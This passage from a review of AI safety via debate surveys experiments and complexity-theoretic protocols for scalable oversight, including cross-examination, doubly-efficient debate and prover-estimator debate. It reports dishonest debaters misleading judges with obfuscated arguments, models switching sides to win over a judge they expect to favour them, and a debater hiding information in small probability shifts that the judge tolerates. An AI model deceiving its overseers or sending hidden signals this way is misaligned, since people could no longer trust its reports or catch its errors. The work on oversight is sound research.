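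More rounds of debate have not clearly helped model judges. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues found that a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became less accurate after two rounds. But stopping early can be a mistake for human judges. Michael and colleagues studied human debates, and in a quarter of those that were judged incorrectly, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

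**Questions and structure.** A judge who can ask questions can clear up a misunderstanding or direct the debaters to the point that matters. Michael and colleagues added questions after trying debates without them. In those earlier debates, debaters couldn't tell whether they had refuted a point, judges stayed confused about basic facts, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. But when Khan and colleagues compared the two formats, human judges were equally accurate with and without questions, and model judges did slightly worse with questions.

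Debaters can also dodge each other's questions. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that the dishonest side in free-form debates often avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from its weak points, so they turned to more structured formats. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) also uses a structured format, in which the two sides debate detective stories and each gets one speech to reconstruct the scene, one to argue its case and one for rebuttal.

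### Speaking order and the debaters' beliefs

If the agents speak in turn, the last speaker can make a point that nobody answers. Irving and colleagues suggest having both agents speak at once, or running two debates with the order reversed. Simultaneous speeches are fairer, but they can be harder to follow because each side replies one round late. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous opening statements followed by speeches in turn. They also held back each round's speeches until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs and the delay could have given them away. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* borrows a solution from competitive debating, which bans new arguments from the final speeches and gives the last word to the side that has to prove its case.

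The evidence on whether speaking order matters is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in the accuracy of model judges between simultaneous and sequential debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found a strong advantage for the second speaker in sequential debates among four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more of these debates than chance would explain.

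Both results could be right, because the two studies measured different things. Kenton and colleagues measured average accuracy. A judge who favours the last speaker will accept more lies when the liar speaks last, but also more truths when the honest debater does, and these effects can cancel out in the average. Carro and colleagues counted wins, because their questions had no agreed right answer. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating.

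Carro and colleagues chose questions that let them study the debaters' own beliefs, which most debate experiments leave out. A debater assigned the wrong answer might believe it, in which case it isn't lying and may argue as well as its opponent. The researchers first asked each model for its view several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent. They then had the models argue both for and against their own views.

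All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which fits the claim that lying is harder. But this advantage helps the judge only if the debaters' beliefs are true. If both debaters believe the same falsehood, the one arguing for it has the advantage.

A different model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without seeing the debates. It rated arguments that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing for a view one doesn't hold may lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people. A developer who rewarded debaters for how good their arguments seemed could end up rewarding insincere ones.

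The study also suggests that an agent allowed to choose its side may pick the one it thinks the judge favours instead of the one that matches its own view. Before the sequential debates, the researchers asked a model which side it wanted to defend and described a judge whose character clashed with the model's own view. The models often switched to the side this judge seemed likely to favour, but they rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge.

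The advantage of sincerity may come partly from the judge's own opinions. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing. If it shared many of the debaters' views, they would win more often when arguing for those views, even if they argued no better. A human judge might also have responded differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a study with 507 human participants, found a benefit from debate for people but not for weaker models.

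## How a long dispute is reduced to one small question for the human

In the photograph game described earlier, a dispute about a whole picture narrowed to the colour of one pixel. Theorists have worked out how far this narrowing can go by treating a debate as a game with exact rules, proving that an honest debater can win it, and counting how much the judge has to do. Their proofs show how much of a long piece of work a judge can leave unread, and under what conditions, but not whether real people judge well.

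### Human judgement as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* represents human judgement as an oracle. In computer science, an oracle is something a program can send a question to and get an answer from, without seeing how the answer was produced. Here the questions are small and have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a particular study contains a clear methodological flaw. The oracle can also stand for outside sources of information, such as a search engine or a sensor.

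A large task then becomes a long calculation that consults the oracle at many points. One example is checking a legal contract drafted by a language model. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and only people can decide whether it is. But having experts read a whole contract closely would cost far too much for a single training label.

The debaters consult the oracle by predicting what people would say, which they can do thousands of times without using any human labour. The judge consults it by putting questions to real people, so the human labour in a debate is measured by the number of questions the judge asks. Theorists try to stop that number growing with the size of the task. People answer questions only during training. After that, the developer trusts the first debater's output unless the second debater objects.

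### P, NP and PSPACE

Theorists usually call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it. To find out what debate adds, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program and asked which problems it could settle with different kinds of help. "Fast" means polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

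The program can solve the problems in the class P without help. If one agent can show it a proposed answer, it can also settle the problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check once found. One example is the logic puzzle in the discussion of critics, where finding values that satisfy every clause may take a long search but checking them is quick.

If two agents take turns, the program can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Some of these problems may take twice as many steps for each bit added to the question. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one example.

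Taking turns adds this much power because each agent has to allow for every possible reply. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes one, Alice is sure to win only if some statement convinces the judge whatever Bob says next. With more turns, Alice is sure to win if:

there is an *x*₁ such that, for every *x*₂, there is an *x*₃ such that … the judge accepts (*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …)

Here *q* is the question, Alice chooses the odd-numbered statements, and Bob chooses the even-numbered ones. By a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem can take this form, with a polynomial number of turns and a polynomial-time judge. A debate with perfect play therefore gives the right answer to any PSPACE problem.

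Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over the number of primes in a large range. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, but there are only six. Bob asks Alice for a separate count for each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a false one. They repeat this with the half he picked until only one number is left.

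| Disputed range | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts for the halves | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. A range of about a million numbers would take 20 rounds, but the judge would still only have to do some simple additions and test one number.

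The same method works for any long calculation. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, Bob says which half contains an error, and they continue with that half. A dispute over a calculation with 2ⁿ steps takes only *n* rounds, so a polynomial number of turns is enough even when the calculation takes exponentially long.

A second agent is not strictly necessary when the calculation doesn't consult an oracle, meaning a black box such as human judgement. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted machine can convince a fast judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that this theorem is false when the calculation may consult an oracle. The result for debate still holds, so theorists who wanted to include human judgement turned to competing agents.

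### Cross-examination on a small circuit

Narrowing a dispute by repeated halving takes many rounds, but cross-examination gets to the disputed step at once. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one, and the judge checks only that step.

A circuit can illustrate this. It breaks a yes-or-no calculation into gates that each combine two values, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. An AND gate gives 1 if both values are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. Suppose a company uses a four-gate circuit to decide whether to pay an invoice. Someone ordered the goods (1), they arrived (1), no subscription covers them (0), the price is not under the spending limit (0), and a manager approved it (1).

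| Gate | Rule | Correct value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordered AND arrived | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | gate 1 OR subscription | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | under the limit OR approved | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (the decision) | gate 2 AND gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

The company should pay, but Alice claims that it should not.

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob names gate 2.
3. The judge reads Alice's value for gate 2, which is 0, and the two values that go into it: 1 for gate 1 and 0 for the subscription.
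4. The judge works out that 1 OR 0 is 1. Alice's value is wrong, so Bob wins.

The judge doesn't need to know whether gates 1, 3 and 4 are right. Alice could have put the error somewhere else, for example by writing 0 for gate 1, but Bob would then have named that gate. If every gate followed from its inputs, the decision would be correct. When Alice's claim is true, she can fill in every gate correctly, and any gate Bob names will pass the check.

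The judge read five bits in this example, two to identify which of the four gates Bob had named and three for the values. Reading the five facts about the invoice would have taken no longer, so cross-examination saves the judge no time on a circuit this small.

Alice also has to fix every value before Bob chooses a gate. With language models, a developer can enforce this kind of commitment by questioning a separate copy of the debater that has no access to the rest of the debate. In the earlier dispute about a coding agent, to defend the sentence "all tests pass", the defender could say it covers only the tests that ran, but then treat it as covering every test when arguing that the software works. A copy asked only what the phrase covers has no information about which meaning would help the defender.

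### How many bits the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by debate query complexity. For a given yes-or-no function, this is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict every time, as long as the honest debater plays well. The bits may come from the input or from what the debaters wrote. The measure does not include the length of the debate, which may be enormous.

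Cross-examination gives an upper bound. For any function that a circuit can compute:

debate query complexity ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, Alice writes down 1,048,576 values. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob has named and three more to check it, 23 in total. For a circuit twice as large, the judge would read only one more bit.

A different game lowers the limit on how many bits the judge reads when a circuit has few layers. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which of its inputs to follow, until they reach one fact that the judge can look up. The judge reads at most one bit per layer plus one for that fact, so a circuit with 10 layers needs at most 11 bits, however many gates it has. Cross-examination is better for a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, where its limit is 23 bits instead of 1,001.

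No debate can do much better than this. If a function depends on all *n* of its input bits, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a million inputs. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so reading only a few bits limits how many places the judge can reach across all possible debates. If an input is out of reach, the judge cannot notice when a change to it reverses the answer. Letting the judge choose places at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

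The main theorem describes all the functions for which the judge's reading grows only logarithmically with the length of the input:

PSPACE/poly = {functions with debate query complexity of at most O(log *n*)}

The "/poly" means that the judge may also use a prepared reference text of polynomial length. This text depends on the length of the input but not on its contents. O(log *n*) means at most a constant times log *n*.

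Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this in two steps. A PSPACE problem has a debate that a polynomial-time judge can settle. Because the judge's checking is itself a calculation, Alice can write it out and Bob can name one faulty gate, so the judge no longer has to do the whole calculation. In the other direction, a judge who reads so few bits can reach only polynomially many places, so a reference table of polynomial size can list everything the judge might do.

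The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however hard the problem is. That figure matches the lower bound. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit needed to check the debate. With *n*³ gates, for example, it is about 63 bits for a million-bit input. This is still very few, but reading a bit is not the same as making a human judgement. The circuits contain no questions for people, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the count, and whether debates between real language models are as efficient.

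### Limiting the honest debater's work

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know the right counts. For a very large range, finding them could take more work than any real system can do, while Alice can make up a false count immediately. A theorem that assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power doesn't account for the liar's advantage.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* removes it for a narrower set of problems. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs far less time than the honest debater.

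Suppose the task is a calculation with *T* steps, some of which query the oracle. With cross-examination, Alice carries out the calculation once and writes down every step. Bob also carries it out once and names the first step where they disagree. The judge reads only the earlier results that this step depends on and asks people at most one question. Each debater's work is roughly proportional to *T*, but the number of questions for people does not grow with *T*. For the contract, a rater would see a fixed number of sentences, however long it was.

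Alice can also propose the solution. For example, a researcher might ask for a plan to answer a scientific question and an argument that the plan is sound. Alice writes both, and Bob can challenge any step of the argument or of the work that follows.

The theorems cover only solutions that a person could have checked by reading everything, given enough time. They offer no guarantee when a system reaches a correct answer but cannot write out its reasoning in checkable steps. Extending them to such answers is one of the paper's open problems.

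### Judges whose answers vary

People disagree with one another, and one person may answer the same question differently on different days, so the paper also considers an oracle that answers at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question.

In a calculation with a million steps, Alice could misstate each probability by one part in a million, and these small errors could add up to a large change in the result. The theorem therefore works best for calculations that are not too sensitive to such errors. A number *K* bounds this sensitivity. If no oracle probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than *K* times that amount. The debate then goes through the calculation one step at a time.

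1. Alice states the probability that the next result is "yes".
2. Alice and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. The outcome is random as long as one of them picked at random.
3. If the outcome is no higher than Alice's probability, the result of the step is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
4. Bob either lets the calculation continue or objects to Alice's probability.
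5. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to people many times. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to the stated probability, and loses if it is not.
6. If Bob never objects, the final result decides the debate.

The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions say to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and estimates that three quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, raters judge only that study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them call it clearly flawed.

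If Alice's claim about the final result is true and Alice is honest, Alice wins at least 60% of the time. If the claim is false and Bob is honest, Alice wins at most 40% of the time. Taking a majority vote over repeated debates widens this gap. With 101 independent debates, the vote would be right about 98% of the time. The researchers also wrote a computer-checked proof of a slightly different version.

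The number of questions for people grows with *K*², not with the length of the calculation, but it can still be very large. When *K* is 1, Alice's probability has to be within about 0.17 percentage points of the raters' answers, and under the protocol's formula, settling one objection takes nearly 20 million answers. A more careful proof could probably lower that figure, but measuring opinion that precisely would still take hundreds of thousands of answers.

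The tolerance also lets Alice pass on information about something other than the question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that she can do this by shifting the probabilities slightly, within the range that the judge accepts. Each shift may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the verdict can still be correct. They suggest having Bob's side look for errors that persist over several rounds, which reduces how much Alice can pass on but gives the judge more to do.

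### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Writing out every step may be impossible for a very large task. Alice can instead split a claim into sub-claims, split one of those, and continue until a person can judge what is left. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, there are 970,299 small claims three levels down. Doubly-efficient debate would need a person to answer only one question, but the debaters might have to work through all 970,299 claims.

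Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, reduce this work by forbidding arguments that one small mistake could overturn.

1. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. These answers have to support Alice's answer to the original claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
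3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues with that one.
4. At the last level, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with Alice's answer.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If Alice had said only 50, a single error could have reversed the conclusion, and Bob might have had to check all 50.

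Fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory, measures this sensitivity and is written *ρ*. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is *ρ*. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by *ρ*. If Alice's conclusion is false, the errors behind it have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

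Bob has to pick an error at every level, so with *d* levels, the chance of catching a false claim in one debate is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. If the limit on *ρ* is 4 and there are three levels, this is 1 in 64. The debate can be repeated to improve these odds, and one loss is enough to expose Alice, since an honest Alice with a sturdy argument never loses. Repeating it 191 times gives a 95% chance of catching the lie and requires people to answer at most 191 questions. The number of debates needed rises steeply with depth, and with ten levels, the same confidence would take about three million.

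Li and colleagues build on prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol for the same class of problems. Its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on how Alice lies. The new protocol's guarantee holds for every question, and each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does. They also prove that the new protocol is instance-optimal, meaning that for any given argument, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can work with substantially fewer than *ρ*ᵈ questions to the oracle.

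These rules make some true claims impossible to defend. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, an honest Alice loses because the majority is too small. A proof with 99 steps, all of which must be right, also fails because its sensitivity is 99. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural for arguments that rest on fuzzy human judgements, and people have reason to distrust a conclusion that one doubtful judgement could reverse. The restriction is much less suitable for mathematics or software, where one wrong step often determines the outcome.

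### Checking a system without an honest opponent

All of these protocols need one honest, competent debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this may be unrealistic, and that the two systems may not be equally able. They return to a single untrusted system and rely on calculations that can tolerate some wrong replies from the oracle. Suppose the final answer would stay the same even if 1% of the oracle's replies changed. The system states every reply it relied on. If its final answer is wrong but the rest of the calculation is right, more than 1% of those replies must be false, and a judge who checks about 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding a false one. Other proof techniques cover the rest of the calculation.

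*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this more efficient by using the fact that a developer can save and restore an AI system's state. The judge asks a question, rewinds the system, and asks another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the judge does not rewind. In a test modelled on the 2018 image experiment, an image classifier served as the oracle in place of a person. The judge consulted it a median of about 76 times, for calculations that would otherwise have needed up to 67 million consultations. The judge saved computing time only on calculations that would otherwise have needed more than about seven million consultations.

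*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) notes that calculations with an oracle cannot, in general, be checked efficiently without some further assumption. Debate assumes an honest opponent, and the single-system methods assume a sturdy calculation. The paper proposes a third option, in which the people or instruments that answer the questions sign their replies digitally so that the system cannot forge them. This would save the judge's time, but they would still have to answer every question the system relied on.

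### Where real ratings differ from the theory

The theorems assume that a dispute divides into steps that a person can check one at a time. Some work does, such as a review of studies, where a rater can judge one study without reading the others. It is less clear how to divide a dispute over whether an essay is persuasive or whether an agent took reasonable risks, because the answer may depend on the work as a whole. Even to judge one sentence in a contract, a rater may have to read definitions scattered over many pages.

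The honest debater also has to find the faulty step, or at least a good way to sample for it. In some long arguments, neither debater can locate the error. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists further conditions that a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to show that a system is safe. These include that training has come close to an equilibrium of the game, and that people's answers reward the truth reliably enough on the questions that reach them in debates.

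Relying on people's answers will not reward the truth if most raters share a false belief. Suppose 70% of raters wrongly believe that a sound study is flawed. In the protocol for varying answers, Alice has to predict those raters' answers to win. If she reports a low probability of the answer "flawed" because the study is sound, Bob can object and the judge will rule for Bob.

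## Errors that neither debater can locate

Cross-examination works if the honest debater can name the faulty step. In a long argument, that debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but not know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated argument problem. They encountered it in 2020 in debates about physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges.

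### How the problem came up in human debates

The researchers wanted judges who could reason well but did not know the physics, so they picked people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. As the earlier *Writeup* explains, the team mostly tested changes to the rules on its own members, so these were trials for improving the rules and not a controlled study.

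Barnes and Christiano's team kept changing the debate rules as dishonest debaters found new ways to win. Some debaters made ambiguous claims and decided later what they had meant, so the team let opponents question a debater's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Others returned repeatedly to the same question, so the team made debaters give up points to choose where the debate went next. But no rule stopped a debater from offering a long argument with one hidden mistake. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying, and finding the mistake required checking every step. They did not test systematically whether other experts could do better.

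They illustrate the method with formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement, F. The debater picks another statement, A, that both sides think is 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition is false. The debater can split each claim in two in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, one of the 1,024 claims is false, and neither side knows which.

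Honest arguments in the trials could also be long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

### Why the judge has no good rule

Suppose an argument depends on all of its 1,000 steps, and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to have one error or none, checking ten random steps and finding them all correct lowers the probability of an error from 50% to only 49.7%.

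The honest opponent can say only that each step is 99.9% likely to be right, which sounds like an endorsement. But if the steps were independent, the probability that all of them were right would be:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In this example, the steps are not independent. Exactly one is wrong, so the argument is certainly unsound, even though each step looks 99.9% likely to be correct. If the steps were either all correct or all wrong, the argument would be 99.9% likely to be sound. The judge can therefore infer very little about the argument from confidence in the individual steps without knowing something about how their errors are related.

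A judge who believes every argument until someone finds a fault will side with the liar. If the judge instead rejects every argument that might contain a hidden fault, an honest debater with 1,000 sound steps will lose as soon as the opponent says, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it." This rule protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but makes debate unusable for many of the questions that need it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would reveal a fault, either because the argument is short or because it would take many faults to overturn it.

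Changing the rules of the debate won't remove this limit if human judgement is a black box. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound which implies that, to be right 95% of the time about the 1,000-step argument, a judge needs at least 900 human judgements, including those an honest opponent looks up. The opponent can avoid this work only if it has another way to find the fault.

An honest debater might instead try to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there were one. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes, to show when this could work. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is intractable. The dishonest debater claims that there are no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest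 debater can likewise say that there is a mistake they can't locate in the proof that the quick test works. But the honest debater can explain that checking such a proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in it is good evidence that there is none.

In the physics debates, the honest side often had no explanation like this. Experts may distrust an argument because they have solved many similar problems and found that this approach usually gets messy. They may be right, but they can't turn that experience into a short series of steps that a layperson can check.

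Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem, but only when the first debater can write out every step. For longer arguments, the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the second debater challenge the first to solve related problems that the second has built around a known solution. For example, the second debater could multiply two large primes and ask the first to find them. A debater who can't find them has no good grounds for claiming that another number of that size has no factors. According to the post, this approach works in some cases and fails in others.

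### How prover-estimator debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, the opponent has to pick out a false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the opponent an easier job. Alice, the prover, still splits claims into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to show where Bob's estimates are wrong.

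Alice first answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. Each round then deals with one claim:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into parts, with an agreed rule for combining them.
3. Bob gives a probability for the first part, and a random draw with that probability makes the part true or false. He does the same for the other parts in turn, taking the earlier draws into account.
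4. The combining rule turns these results into an outcome for the whole claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. Alice gains or loses points depending on how the outcome compares with Bob's earlier probability.
6. She picks one part, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the claim, and that verdict replaces the random outcome. If the rounds count down from *d* to 0, the reward in round *k* is:

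Alice's reward = *r*ᵏ × direction × (outcome − Bob's earlier probability)

The direction is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Suppose Bob gave a claim 70% and Alice said that was too high. If his estimates for the claim's parts also imply 70%, she averages zero. If they imply only 40%, she averages 0.3 times *r*ᵏ, because Bob has contradicted himself by 30 percentage points in the direction she named.

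The number *r* is at most a quarter, so the stakes rise each round. With typical settings from the theorem, they rise 80-fold. Alice also gets a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

If Alice is honest and Bob starts with a false estimate, Bob must either move towards the truth in some round or keep lying until a person judges the last claim. Alice can then collect a reward that outweighs everything she lost earlier.

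If Alice is lying, Bob doesn't have to find the fault. Suppose she splits the faulty 1,000-step argument into ten parts, then 100, then 1,000 single steps. Bob gives the whole argument a 0% chance of being right and each of the first ten parts 90%. His later estimates depend on the earlier draws, so exactly one part always comes out false. If he treated the parts as independent, all ten would come out true 35% of the time, and Alice could gain by saying that 0% was too low. Bob then gives 99% to each part in the second split and 99.9% to each step in the third. If Alice says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 when the chosen step is right and loses 0.999 when it is wrong. She can't tell which step is wrong either, so her average gain is zero.

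### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result for an honest Alice and one for a dishonest Alice. Here *n* is the length of the question in bits, and *ε* is a tolerance for errors in Bob's estimates.

- An honest Alice who can answer every part correctly, and whose argument is stable, averages at least (1 − *ε*)/*n* on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by *n*, plus a small amount that he can reduce by doing more work.

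Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Suppose she commits to a strategy and Bob then gives nearly his best response. At any equilibrium of this kind, provided that honest, stable arguments exist for nearly all questions:

probability that Alice answers correctly > 1 − 4*ε*

With *ε* at 0.01, Alice is right on more than 96% of questions.

### The stability condition

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its parts cause even smaller errors in the probability of its conclusion. The main theorem requires that if Bob's probability for every part is within *ε* of the truth, the probability these estimates imply for the whole claim is within *ε*/2 of the truth. If *ε* is 0.1, errors of up to 10 percentage points in each part must change the conclusion's probability by less than 5 percentage points.

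Suppose a claim about a drug is true if at least three of five independent trials support it, and all five do. If Bob is only 90% sure of each trial's result, the probability that at least three support the claim is still 99.1%. This argument is stable because his doubts lower the conclusion's probability by less than one percentage point from certainty. A dose calculation with five steps that must all be right is unstable. If Bob is 90% sure of each step, the probability that all five are right is only 59%, a drop of 41 points.

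Without stability, Bob can get away with calling a sound argument faulty. Even if all 1,000 steps were right, he could give the same estimates as before: 0% for the argument, then 90%, 99% and 99.9%. These estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice earns nothing on average until a person confirms the last step, and then she gains only 0.001. Telling her apart from a liar could take around a thousand debates, which is no better than checking steps at random.

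Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, stress that the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because an honest Alice may lose the debate if her argument is unstable, but instability does not help a dishonest Alice. In code review, for example, Alice might have to supply enough tests that the case for her program does not depend on any one of them. If she writes one giant function that is probably full of bugs, Bob can give her claims low probabilities without finding any of them.

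One way to make an argument stable is to support each human judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. But safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol can't check. For example, five drug trials that all used the same faulty instrument would look like a stable argument.

### The critics and the replies

In the comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes praises the proof but says it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argues that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020, because the stability condition excludes any proof in which every step has to be right. Jacob Pfau co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among its requirements. He asks whether the result is still important because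 it turns the problem from one of safety into one of usefulness. Barnes replies that she had always seen it as a problem of usefulness, since a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The new protocol improves on this for stable arguments, which an honest debater can now win, but for a long proof with no room for error it does little better than having the judge refuse to decide.

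They also disagree about how much the condition rules out. Chen and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, consider the condition natural for human judgements, and suggest meeting it by rephrasing questions or asking several people. Barnes allows that the honest debaters in her trials might have built more robust arguments from independent lines of evidence, but she thinks it is easy to find things that an AI system knows and cannot support this way. Pfau proposes testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence could support that argument.

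Irving agrees with Barnes that the question needs more experiments. He thinks most studies since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wants future studies to use well-trained human judges and to test whether debate is highly reliable, not just whether it beats a baseline.

Another commenter asks what happens if Alice knows where the fault is and Bob doesn't. Irving replies that the theorem, like earlier versions of debate, assumes the two have similar abilities. He adds that Bob may also need access to Alice's reasoning.

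### Learning the honest strategy

The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the proof gives no practical way to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, which requires knowing the right answers. Their bound on the work required also grows with 2^(2*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. With *ε* at 0.1, and ignoring unknown constants, *q* would be at least 80 and this factor alone would be about 10⁴⁸. A trained model might need far less work, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

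Brown-Cohen and Irving expect the exact protocol to be too restrictive for training. They suggest keeping its main features, such as an estimator that only has to express reasonable uncertainty and a prover that is rewarded for predicting the estimator's inconsistencies.

The first attempt to train models this way failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to debate answers to QuALITY reading questions, with stronger AI models judging the final claims in place of people. It trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to earn rewards by exposing the estimator's errors. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the original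 claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from them in training. But their prover barely changed during training, so the experiment is weak evidence of where successful training would lead. The models were small, the debates were short, and the AI judges' verdicts were noisy. Guan and Hou also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the protocol can handle the problem it was designed for.

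## Agents that work together to settle a disagreement

In every form of debate described so far, one agent gains what the other loses. Some researchers object that this rewards winning, and that an agent assigned the wrong answer can win only by misleading the judge. Two recent schemes still use two agents but ask them to find the right answer together.

### What competing debaters do

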